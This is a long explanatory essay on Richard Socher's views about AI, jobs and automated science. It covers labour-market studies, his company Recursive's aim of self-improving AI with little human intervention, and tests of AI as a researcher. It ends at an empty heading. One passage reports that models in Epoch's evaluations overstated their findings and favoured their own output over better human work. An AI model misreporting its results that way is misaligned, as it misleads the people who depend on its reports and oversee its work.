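# Richard Socher on AI, Jobs and the Future of Work

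## Who Richard Socher is and how his position developed

Richard Socher is a German computer scientist. In the early 2010s he was among the first researchers to apply neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, to human language. He has since founded or co-founded the AI companies MetaMind, You.com and Recursive, and the venture fund AIX Ventures. In interviews, short posts and a 2026 book, *The Eureka Machine*, he argues that AI will make people more productive and better off, as earlier waves of automation did, though some workers will suffer during the transition.

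Socher began studying linguistic computer science at Leipzig in 2003, moved to computer vision for his master's degree in Saarbrücken, and did his doctorate at Stanford from 2009 to 2014. He told the host Nathan Labenz in Cognitive Revolution's *Amazing Answers* that language researchers there wrote papers about beautiful statistical models but spent most of their programming time on "feature engineering". This meant writing out by hand the clues a program should use, such as whether a word starts with a capital letter or appears on a list of cities. A neural network can learn such clues from examples. Socher published his first neural-network paper in 2010 and received many rejections.

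He won a faculty post but gave it up for MetaMind, a startup that offered businesses general-purpose neural networks. Most customers didn't know what those were. Salesforce, the business software company, bought MetaMind in 2016 and made Socher its chief scientist. Two years later, his team built a single model that handled ten different language tasks by treating each one as a question, such as "What is the summary of this text?" or "What is its mood?" Reviewers rejected the paper describing it, but OpenAI cited the paper in its early GPT papers, and Socher calls the work the invention of prompt engineering, which means steering a model through the wording of a request. At Salesforce he also co-authored the AI Economist, a simulation of tax policy that is separate from his opinions about jobs.

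You.com followed in 2020 as a search engine that put a language model into its results. Its first users scrolled past the AI summaries because they mistook them for advertisements. After ChatGPT captured the consumer market, You.com turned to businesses, and it now sells other companies search infrastructure for their AI systems. Socher started AIX Ventures in 2021 to organize his personal investing. The World Economic Forum's profile page, *Richard Socher*, credits him with early backing for nine "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars.

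Socher earns money when people adopt AI. You.com sells it, AIX Ventures owns shares in firms that sell it, and Recursive's valuation depends on AI becoming far more capable than it is now. This gives him an obvious motive to tell the public that things will turn out well, which is a good reason to check his claims against evidence from people with less at stake. His motive does not make the claims false, and some of them, such as that the transition could turn violent, are unlikely to help sell AI.

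### Tasks and jobs

Arguments about AI and work quickly go wrong when people use one word for several different events. A job is made up of many tasks. A dental receptionist, for example, books appointments, fills in insurance forms, chases unpaid bills and calms frightened children. AI usually takes over individual tasks before it takes over whole jobs.

Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do, as when patients book online instead of phoning a receptionist. Augmentation means that a machine helps a person who stays in the job do more or better work. For example, a receptionist who corrects insurance forms drafted by software can send out forty in a morning instead of fifteen. Displacement means that workers lose jobs or income because machines have taken over their tasks. If a practice that used to employ two receptionists now needs only one, the other is displaced.

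The same software can lead to any of these outcomes. Whether someone loses a job because paperwork gets faster depends on what the practice does with the free hours, and above all on whether more patients are waiting to be seen. Workers can also be displaced without being dismissed, if they keep their profession but earn less from it. Socher's example, in his 2026 interview with Thought Economics, is an illustrator who once charged a thousand dollars for a picture and now competes with the AI images on every blog.

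### From "no credible research path" to Recursive

In 2017 the public argument about AI was largely about Elon Musk's warnings. Lashinsky (2017), in *Why At Least One AI Expert Isn’t Worried About AI taking Over*, a short profile for *Fortune*, presented Socher as the calm expert on the other side. Socher said there was "no credible research path, currently," towards conscious AI that sets its own goals. He was describing the research of the time, and he made no forecast about how capable AI without its own goals might become. Biased training data worried him more. Lashinsky wrote that Socher was not complacent about the changes AI would bring, but quoted nothing from him about jobs.

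Three months later Socher made the case himself in *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Is Distracting Us From the Real Task* (2018), again for *Fortune*. He called the doomsday scenarios "compelling fictions" and spent most of the article on bias, with examples such as a résumé-reading system that preferred European-American names. He discussed work only briefly. He predicted a new role, the "AI Monitor", for people who check what goes into an AI system and what comes out. He expected AI to make people of every skill level more productive and leave them more time for creative tasks. He listed automated transport and food production among the benefits but did not mention truck drivers or farm workers.

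He praised Year Up, a training scheme that taught technology and finance to 4,000 low-income young adults a year. Within six months of graduating, 84% of them were in college or employed. But he wanted to bring a wider range of people into computing so that the systems they built would be less biased. He did not discuss retraining people whose work AI takes over.

In August 2023, Socher appeared on the investment podcast 20VC in an episode billed in its title as explaining why artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is Far Away" (20VC, *Does Value Accrue to Incumbents or Startups in the AI Race*, 2023). AGI usually means AI that can handle about as wide a range of mental work as a person can. According to the extracts published by Deciphr, a site that turns podcasts into text, Socher said that AGI still needed "a lot of research breakthroughs". He thought AI was at the start of an exponential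 improvement, but that people were wrong to assume the exponential would simply continue. He pointed to image generation, where he already saw growth bending into an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off.

The host, Harry Stebbings, asked him about job displacement, noting that earlier industrial transitions took decades and this one might take years. Socher said he felt empathy for the people affected. He wanted social systems to support some of them and help them learn new skills or use the new tools in their existing jobs.

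His talk with Labenz, which seems to date from early 2024, shows that much of the apparent change in his timeline comes from shifts in the meaning of "AGI". He said he had long understood the term to mean a conscious system that sets its own goals and outthinks all of humanity, but companies had since adopted a more easily reached definition, partly for marketing reasons. He offered one such definition, AI that can automate 80% of jobs to 80% effectiveness, and thought it plausible within a few years if one counts only jobs that people do entirely on a computer. He would not guess when AI might meet the older definition. He said nobody was working on AI that sets its own goals, because nobody would spend billions on a system that might prefer to watch the sunset.

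In August 2025, Socher returned to the idea of superintelligence but described it differently. He said in Juniper Networks' *Agentic AI and the Future of Intelligence with Richard Socher* (2025) that AGI had either existed for a while or was about three years away, depending on the definition. The next level was superintelligence, which now meant AI that is better than all humans working together on a task. He no longer included consciousness or the ability to set goals. In the Labenz interview, he had doubted that he would ever call a system fully superintelligent unless it set its own goals, and dropping that condition made superintelligence something an engineering team could aim at.

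Such a team already existed when Thought Economics published its interview on 27 March 2026, the date given in You.com's notice, *What Does It Actually Take to Build AI That Works* (2026). In the interview, Socher described the history of his field as a series of human jobs that machines automated. Researchers first designed features by hand, and neural networks took that over. They then designed a separate network for each task, until one general model made this unnecessary. Now they write prompts and tune each new model by intuition. Recursive aims to have AI do that too, with much less human intervention than at any other lab. Socher called this "the next — and maybe last — level" on the way to superintelligence, less than three years after the podcast about AGI being far away.

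Recursive was founded in December 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by the blogger stephenvantran (2026) in *A 20-Person Startup Raised $500M to Build God*. The Next Web (2026) reported that it launched publicly on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding and a valuation of $4.65 billion. On its home page, Recursive gives its aim as "self-improving superintelligence to automate knowledge discovery". It plans to start with AI research and then apply the same method to every other science. The system proposes an idea for better AI, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The process is modelled on evolution, which accumulates varied discoveries and keeps making new ones from old ones.

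When Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million cloud-computing agreement in July, Recursive reported that its system had set new records on three benchmarks, including the NanoGPT Speedrun, a race to train a small language model in the least time. Socher had said in the 2025 interview that AI would come to dominate any field where a computer can verify or simulate the answer, so one would expect such a system to do well first on specialised benchmarks like these, which have a clear score.

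It is not entirely clear how this fits with his old remark about the sunset. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, describes a system that finds its own limitations, writes its own benchmarks and rewrites its own code. GV co-led the funding, so it has an interest in how the company is portrayed. The system described is closer to AI that sets its own goals than anything Socher thought worth funding in 2024, though he could fairly answer that choosing the next experiment is different from choosing what the experiments are for. His co-founder Jeff Clune sounds more troubled, and writes of "tremendous risks" and sleepless nights in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. Recursive promises to put safety first, and Socher maintains that several competing superintelligences would push the risk of catastrophe towards zero.

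### Whether his optimism about work moved too

Socher has been optimistic about where AI will lead since 2018, but he has come to expect a considerably rougher transition. In 2018 he described a future of more productive and more creative work in which nobody seemed to lose. By 2023 he expected some people to lose out and wanted help for them. He told Labenz that AI would disrupt the job market more than agriculture, the steam engine or electricity had, but that afterwards there would be more wealth and new jobs to replace the old ones. He didn't expect this to happen overnight, since some companies had still not moved to the cloud and parts of Germany still lacked full internet coverage. In the Thought Economics interview he said he expected reactions to AI similar to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed weaving machines, and could already see some.

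The steadiness of his optimism is a little suspicious. In 2023 he expected AI to plateau, which supported his optimism because a technology that levels off leaves plenty for people to do. By 2026 he no longer expected a plateau but was still optimistic, mainly because, he says, humanity usually ended up better off after past waves of automation. But the loom and the tractor each took over a limited set of tasks, and people moved to others. Socher himself described superintelligence in 2025 as AI that beats all of humanity working together, which might leave people very little to do. History contains no example of that, so the argument from precedent is weaker for the machine he is now trying to build than it was for the software he sold at Salesforce. His optimism now depends more on his other arguments, chiefly that hands-on work is hard to automate.

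Almost all of this comes from conversations, most of them friendly. The Thought Economics interviewer told Socher that one of his essays had changed the interviewer's mind about AI safety. The 2023 remarks come from an automatic transcript that spells You.com "U.com", although two of the lines reappear in 20VC's own transcript of a later compilation. When Thought Economics asked about "constructive optimism", his name for the belief that technology is the best answer to most problems, he replied that he should probably write it out in more detail. *The Eureka Machine* is his only book on the subject, and he has published no full economic model of how many jobs will go, how soon others will replace them and what happens to wages in between. A prediction that new jobs will come, with no number or date, is very hard to prove wrong and can only be tested in pieces, against data that other people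 have collected.

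## Which jobs he expects to change, and why he thinks work will not run out

One of Socher's predictions does come with a date. 20VC's page for the 2023 episode promises to explain why carpenters will earn more than software engineers "in 10 years", which would be about 2033. The phrasing is the show's own, but Deciphr's extracts contain most of the reasoning:

1. AI learns from data, so the more digital data a job produces, the sooner AI can automate it.
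2. Physical work produces little data of this kind, so people go on doing it for longer.
3. As digital work gets cheaper, physical work becomes relatively expensive and holds up everything that depends on it.
4. Carpenters therefore gain on software engineers, and AI cannot multiply GDP, a country's total output, by a hundred.

### Data and automation

Software engineers leave a record of almost everything they do. Their computers keep the code, every change to it and the result of every test, and an AI system can learn from all of this. A carpenter who planes a door to fit a crooked frame leaves no similar record of the work. Socher added that companies keep many data sets in private databases, so a developer who can't see those records may find even a thoroughly digital job hard to automate.

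This matches the way today's AI works. Older software could only follow rules that a programmer had written. The economists Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI now learns from examples. Given enough of them, it can pick up skills that nobody knows how to put into rules, such as recognising a friend in a baby photo.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also provides some evidence from American payroll records. It distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. In these records, employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. Socher's claim is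 slightly different because it concerns data recorded while people do a job, rather than written descriptions of how to do it. The findings also suggest that experience stops protecting workers once someone finds a way to record what they have learned.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven methods of estimating how exposed each occupation is to AI, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or already helps with. The methods published since 2021 rate physical occupations as less exposed, as Socher would expect. An earlier method, which searched the text of patents, rated engineers and applied scientists as highly exposed. Records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do show high exposure in teaching, coaching and advising. Those jobs produce much less data than programming does, so the amount of data can't fully explain which jobs are exposed.

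### The physical bottleneck

Socher told 20VC that physical tasks would become "the new bottleneck" and slow overall progress. The economist William Baumol described a similar effect in the 1960s. When some industries become more productive and others don't, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending and limit how fast the economy can grow.

An invented example shows how tight the limit could be. Suppose that making something costs $100, of which $30 pays for physical work and $70 for digital work. If AI made the digital work free, it would cost $30 to make, so $100 would buy about 3.3 times as much as before, and no further improvement in digital work could raise that figure. If digital work became ten times cheaper instead of free, the cost would be $37 and $100 would buy about 2.7 times as much. In general, free digital work multiplies output per dollar by one divided by the physical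 share of costs, so a hundredfold gain needs a physical share of 1% or less.

The example assumes that people keep buying the same mix of things and that physical work doesn't get any cheaper. The gain would be larger if they switched to things that need little physical work, such as films and software. The example also covers only output. An economy that produced 3.3 times as much per dollar would be very rich, but it might still employ far fewer people at desks. Socher's argument is a good reply to those who expect explosive growth, but it gives programmers less reason to think their jobs are safe.

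In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an analysis for the trading firm Citadel Securities, Flight (2026) argues that shortages of computing power and electricity constrain AI more than the models' ability does. Flight also sees growing evidence that data centres are creating a lot of construction jobs, which benefits carpenters.

How long the bottleneck lasts depends largely on robots. According to Autor and Thompson, Amazon is trying to replace more than 500,000 warehouse jobs with robots, though it expects this to take decades. Carpentry may take longer to automate than warehouse work, because an old house is far less orderly than a warehouse.

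Socher's second step depends on the assumption that a machine needs plenty of data about a physical job before it can do it. If skills learned mostly from text and images carry over to controlling a body, a shortage of data about physical work may protect the people who do it less than he supposed.

AI could also ease the bottleneck indirectly. In a conversation published by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), the economist Chad Jones discussed how large numbers of AI agents might design better robots, for example by running simulations until they found a hand that grips as well as a human one. If Recursive succeeds in automating research, it may help remove the bottleneck that Socher's 2023 argument relied on.

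Even if robots stay clumsy until 2033, carpenters won't necessarily earn more than software engineers. Carpenters' pay depends on how many other people take up the trade, and office workers who had lost their jobs would have good reason to retrain as carpenters.

### The lump of labour and the farm

Physical work could not easily absorb everyone who now works at a screen, and Socher doesn't think they will need to move into it. He set out a broader argument in a LinkedIn post in late 2025, which Rajiv Pant, a technology executive, quotes and paraphrases in *Richard Socher nailed the future of work with AI*. Pant is a friend of Socher's and has advised You.com since its founding, so his article is not an independent check.

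Socher expects AI to automate some tasks in knowledge work while the total amount of work grows. The same happened when tractors took over most farm work and new industries employed the people whom farms no longer needed. When machines make something cheaper, people have money left over for other things, which somebody has to produce. People who fear mass unemployment assume instead that there is a fixed amount of work, so that whatever machines do is lost to people. Economists call this assumption the lump of labour fallacy.

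"The future of work is all of us becoming managers of AI," Socher wrote, comparing the change to an employee's first promotion to managing other people. Workers will have to learn to delegate clearly, specify what they want and build trust. A bookkeeper, for example, might stop entering invoices and instead tell an AI system how to classify them, decide which ones it must send back for review and check a sample every week. In a 2023 interview with the German IT company Bechtle, Socher had already said that people would probably not work less, only more productively, and that new jobs would replace the ones that disappeared.

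The farming figures need correcting. In Pant's paraphrase, 90% of people worked in agriculture 150 years ago and 5% feed the world today. Socher told Thought Economics that 95% of people worked in the fields then. Both starting figures are far too high for the United States, where roughly half of workers were on farms in the 1870s, according to census counts. The US share was last near 90% in about 1790 and is now below 2%. Nobody officially counted the whole world's workers in the 1870s, but the 5% figure is too low for the world today, since the International Labour Organization estimates that about a quarter of all workers still farm.

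Even with that correction, farming's share of American workers fell from half to almost none, and the country did not run out of jobs. But the decline took about 150 years, at an average of a third of a percentage point a year. At that speed, much of the change can happen as farmers' children choose other work, and few people have to start again at fifty. Socher expects AI to disrupt the job market more than the mechanisation of agriculture did, so the comparison is weakest on what matters most to people in mid-career, whether they will have to start again.

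When machines made food cheap, people spent most of the savings on other things, because they can eat only so much. Farm jobs disappeared even though jobs in general did not. Whether an occupation shrinks depends on how much more of its product people buy when the price falls. Suppose AI doubles what each software engineer can produce. If customers then want twice as much software, the number of engineers stays the same. If they want three times as much, it rises by half, and if they want only 50% more, it falls by a quarter.

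Flight is betting on the happier outcome and cites the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led England to burn more coal. The same could happen with software. But Socher told Bechtle that workers in some services might become five to ten times more efficient. Demand for those services would have to grow just as much to keep them all in the same work. He seemed to accept that demand might not grow that much, because he said an employer could move "many of them" to other roles.

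### Who gets the new work

The amount of work can grow, contrary to the lump of labour fallacy, but the new work may not go to the people who lost the old work, or pay as well. Autor and Thompson make this objection to the argument in general, not to Socher in particular, and they agree with much of what he says. They also reject the lump of labour fallacy, and they name a second, the "lump of expertise" fallacy, the belief that there is only so much new expertise for people to master. American statistical agencies, for example, did not recognise the job of web designer before 1990 or data scientist before 2018. But they argue that new expertise usually benefits different people from those who lost work, and that factory workers displaced by automation rarely became programmers.

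Their best evidence comes from accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Forty years ago, both did routine work that computers seemed certain to take over. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% and their employment has fallen by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% and their employment has grown by 175%.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software took over easy tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so those who could earned more. Scanners and inventory systems took over difficult tasks, such as tracking stock and working out prices, and left counting and shelving. Many more people could do that work, so employers could pay them less. Across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, wages rose by about 18% when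 the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a large but not unusual change.

It is therefore uncertain how many of Socher's managers of AI there will be and how well they will be paid. If AI does the easy tasks and leaves people to judge whether a contract or a diagnosis is sound, the managers will be few and well paid, like accounting clerks. If instead AI supplies most of the judgement and anyone who can write a clear request can do the rest, there will be plenty of managers and they will earn less. Socher says that all of us will become managers of AI and compares the skill to using a computer, but a skill that everybody has rarely earns much extra pay.

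People could keep their jobs even if AI became better than they are at everything. Computing power would still be limited, so its owners would do best to use it where it earned the most and leave some tasks to people. But no employer would pay a person more than the cost of having AI do the same task, which might be very little. Many people could therefore face hardship even with full employment.

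Socher's claim that humanity usually ended up better off after each wave of automation could be true even if the gains took decades to arrive. Autor and Thompson note that factories wiped out the handloom weavers quite rapidly after 1815, and that industrial innovation had been raising productivity for five decades before working-class living standards began to rise. A weaver who lost their livelihood at thirty could easily have died before conditions improved.

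The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who gave a keynote on the subject at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, partly agrees with Socher. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects AI to amplify what people can do, and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He advises people to build taste, judgement and skills that complement AI, which is close to Socher's advice about learning to manage it. But he also says that the jobs of the future will be radically different and require a lot of adaptation. He presents AI's effects as similar to those of earlier technologies unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, which Recursive is trying to build.

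### Software engineers and the payroll records

On 3 May 2026 Socher (2026) complained on X of "so much negative thinking and panic about AI" and predicted that everyone would be more productive "once it's settled". His own comment was general, but the post he shared offered evidence, quoting Flight's finding that demand for software engineers was accelerating. The finding is relevant because software engineers' work is entirely digital, so if AI is displacing anyone, it should be displacing them.

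Flight found that software job postings on the website Indeed had risen by 18% since May 2025, while postings of all kinds had fallen by 4%. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* had pointed to the same rise in February, and some readers suggested that firms were hiring engineers only to install the AI that would later replace them. Flight therefore checked other fields exposed to AI. Postings had risen by 18% in accountancy and by 9% in both customer service and banking and finance, but legal postings had fallen by 4%. He also analysed 9,646 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. In 43% of cases they described AI as a complement to their workers, and in only 5% as a substitute.

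This is evidence against a collapse in demand for exposed workers, but it is weaker than it looks. Software postings hit a low point in May 2025, so measuring from then makes any recovery look larger. Postings also don't always lead to hires, and AI may lead employers to advertise more jobs that they have little intention of filling. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a broader study of 110 economies, which found that online postings for more exposed occupations had declined relative to others since the release of ChatGPT. The decline was not significantly steeper for junior jobs than for senior ones.

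In the full version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, in firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment changes in each since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They found no sign of widespread displacement. Total employment in these firms grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it grew by about 4%.

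Young workers fared much worse. Employment among those aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and base pay has hardly responded. The losses are largest where people use AI mainly for automation, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly for augmentation.

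Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) studied Danish firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They compared each firm's later employment with its trend in 2021 and 2022. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen about 11% further below trend than at similar firms without AI. In occupations exposed to AI, the gap was about 25%. Here too the firms had cut hiring, not wages, and the effect was too small to show in Denmark's total employment. The firms chose whether to adopt AI, so whatever led them to adopt it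 may also have led them to hire less.

The whole decline came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Large adopters moved towards less exposed occupations but kept their total headcount on trend. This is roughly what Socher told Bechtle a sensible employer would do.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), however, in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in American survey data for June to August 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting those who had stopped looking but still wanted a job did not change the result. This contradicts the payroll studies less than it seems to, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead is not unemployed.

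The losses might also appear in pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It reported a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. This is almost the reverse of the American and Danish payroll results. The payroll studies deserve more weight on this point because they use individual workers' pay records instead of comparing whole occupations.

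The evidence up to late 2026 generally supports Socher's claim that work is not running out. It does not show that early-career workers are safe, and they matter a great deal to his idea of managers of AI. Autor and Thompson observe that basic coding is trivial for a senior engineer but is a junior engineer's main expertise. Junior engineers learn to judge code largely by writing it. If firms let AI do that work and stop hiring beginners, it is unclear where future managers will learn what to check.

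## Faster science and more productive knowledge work

Socher is confident about jobs largely because he is confident about growth, which he thinks comes from science. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), a talk to AI engineers on 1 July, he acknowledged that many people worry about AI taking jobs but said it would very likely "increase the economy massively". He said more science would lead to more technology, and so to more growth and a better life for most people. *The Eureka Machine*, which PublicAffairs published on 22 September, argues for automating science.

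### A century in a decade

According to the publisher of *The Eureka Machine*, researchers publish more papers than ever, but their expertise has grown narrower and scientific progress is slowing. Socher expects AI to reverse this and produce "a century's worth of breakthroughs in just the next decade" by connecting every stage of research, from hypothesis to experiment and from data to theory.

That is the wording of a sales page. Socher is just as ambitious when he speaks for himself, but he gives later dates. In the July talk he described a machine that would eventually invent nearly everything humanity has yet to invent. He compared AI to flight, which went from the Wright brothers to the Moon in about sixty years, and guessed that AI might need thirty to go from worse than people at everything to better at any specific task. In an earlier interview on the podcast Keen On America, he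 predicted major breakthroughs in fusion and biology over twenty years. TBPN Digest's *Richard Socher on You.com, enterprise AI search* (2025) summarises his fund's bet on AI in biology as a "multi-decade opportunity".

Making a century of scientific progress in a decade means going ten times as fast, but there is no agreed way to count breakthroughs. If science has slowed, a hundred years at today's pace would bring less progress than the hundred years that produced penicillin and the transistor, which makes the forecast easier to meet.

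The evidence for a slowdown is fairly good. In *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith lists several papers that found one. The best known, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones and colleagues, calculated that keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The usual explanation, Smith writes, was that scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

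Socher prefers another explanation, from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. As science splits into more specialties, fewer people work on each. If Lem was right, an AI system that has read every field should help quickly, for example by noticing that chemists have already solved a problem that is holding up geologists. If instead the easy discoveries are gone, AI still supplies cheap researchers, but each discovery will keep costing more than the last.

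Socher's machine would use a large group of AI agents to work across existing knowledge, measurements, simulations and a physical laboratory. The publisher says the book's examples include simulated life forms accurate down to the subcellular level. The biologists Charlotte Bunne and Aviv Regev describe a similar project called the virtual cell. This model learns from laboratory measurements and predicts how a cell will respond to something nobody has tried.

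Suppose researchers want to stop a tumour cell from dividing. The agents read what biologists have published about the cell's growth signals and propose several thousand ways to block them. They try each one on the simulated cell and keep the best twenty, which a laboratory tests on real cells. Twelve work as predicted. The eight failures are more useful, because they show where the simulation is wrong. The agents correct it, and if the same error keeps turning up, they propose a new theory of how the signals interact. Today different groups often carry out these steps, and they may take years to learn of one another's results.

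The publisher quotes reviews from *Kirkus Reviews* and *Publishers Weekly* that praise the book as clear and accessible. Two of the book's endorsements come from Marc Benioff, Socher's former boss at Salesforce, and Christopher Manning, who supervised his doctorate. These reviews and endorsements are little help in judging whether science will speed up tenfold.

### Mathematics in 2026

The best evidence for the forecast comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann showed that the distribution of the prime numbers depends on where a certain function equals zero, and he conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. The science writer Philip Ball writes in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (2026)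 that the proof takes up 250,000 pages and 17 million lines of code. People can't realistically read it, but Lean, a program that checks each logical step, has accepted it.

Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and the computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Ball instead credits Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the problem in August with one of Anthropic's models. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of that work, which was unpublished at the time. OpenAI denies having seen the work.

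Both problems were among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians solved one of the seven over the next quarter-century, then solved two more with AI in under four months. A tenfold speed-up in mathematics therefore already looks like a cautious forecast.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, however, because a computer can verify the answers. Lean, for example, can check a proof without a laboratory experiment or clinical trial. The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that computers do well in such closed spaces, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed. In the 1980s people credited the program BACON with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it had received data that already fitted them, and separating those data from the noise had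 required contact with the world.

Collins concludes that AI can never make a genuine scientific discovery without taking part in a community of scientists. "Never" seems too strong, since agents can increasingly work alongside scientists in laboratories. Anthropic announced in September that a system of 950 agents had made a discovery in molecular biology, although MIT Technology Review Japan (2026) reported that some people doubt whether the AI should get the credit. But Collins's narrower point applies to the tumour example. When eight treatments fail, either the simulation is wrong or somebody contaminated the dishes, and the agents can't use a program like Lean to find out which.

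### Tests of AI as a researcher

Socher wants to automate AI research first, because AI is made of code and can now write code. In July he showed what Recursive's system had done so far. One task was to train a small chat model as well as possible in five minutes, and the system cut the prediction error from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, it cut the training time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Both gains are just under 3%, on problems that dozens of people had already worked on. The organisers note in their write-up of the talk that the main idea behind the first result builds on existing techniques. Socher said none of this was full self-improvement, because the system had improved other small models, not itself.

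The research group Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the method.

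In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch then gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model fully met Epoch's standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

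The models also judged their own work badly, which is more worrying for Socher than their scores. In October they overstated their findings in their write-ups, and in November they preferred their own output to better work by people. His cycle depends on the system checking each result before choosing the next experiment. A system that overrates its results will build later experiments on earlier mistakes, and this can go on longer when people intervene less.

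### Laboratories and clinical trials

Socher's argument about the physical bottleneck applies to laboratories too. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2025) that AI can now produce hypotheses far faster than anyone can check them, which could hinder science instead of helping it. Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research organisation FutureHouse, said in the Hard Fork podcast episode *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025) that experiments and clinical trials were the real constraint. He sells AI for science, so he had little reason to play down what it can do.

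Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to develop, seven of them in trials. If AI did everything else instantly, the drug would still take seven years, so development would be only 1.7 times as fast. For development to be ten times as fast, trials and other physical steps could take no more than a tenth of the original time.

Socher has two good answers. The first is that companies can test many drugs at once, so the number of new drugs per year could rise tenfold even if each took as long as before. That would need far more patients, hospitals and money, and a drug that AI discovered in 2034 would still not reach pharmacies until 2041, too late for the promised decade. The second, better answer is that improved simulations could raise the success rate of trials. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, and if that rose to five in ten, the same trials would yield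 five times as many drugs. Trials therefore limit medicine, much as physical work limits the economy, but less than it first appears. A century of medical progress by 2036 still seems unlikely, though a century of progress in mathematics and parts of computer science is quite plausible.

### What is left for researchers

In July, Socher told the engineers that perhaps they should all be fired from engineering and put in charge of an AI engineer. He thought most of them would be excited to escape "the nitty gritty". Many mathematicians, though, went into their field for the detailed work.

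Three researchers at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and so before the Riemann proof. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and some who expect to leave may stay. But if they do leave, mathematics will face the same shortage of future managers as software. The science blog 4gravitons predicts "quieter, more personal AI apocalypses" as people lose the kind of work that defined them.

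Ball argues that proofs are only part of mathematics and that people must still interpret them and explain why they matter. A 250,000-page proof leaves much to interpret. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer similarly maintain that scientists have more to do than ever. But AI can also write explanations, and Socher's theory of progress suggests that it will take over this work. He said in July that whenever AI researchers replace a manual process with a learned one, "improvements will follow". Managing an AI system is a manual process. Recursive wants its system to choose experiments and check results, which is most of what a research manager does, with little human help.

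Socher's best reply would be that deciding what to discover is different from discovering it. No experiment can settle whether the next billion dollars should go to malaria or to fusion, because the answer depends on what people want. People could reasonably keep that decision for themselves even if AI were better at everything else. But this would give only a few people a role, rather than making everyone a manager, since a small committee could set the goals for 10,000 agents. A stronger argument would be that ten times as many promising drugs would create a great deal of work for nurses and technicians in clinics and laboratories, until robots could do it.

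### Productivity once the technology has settled

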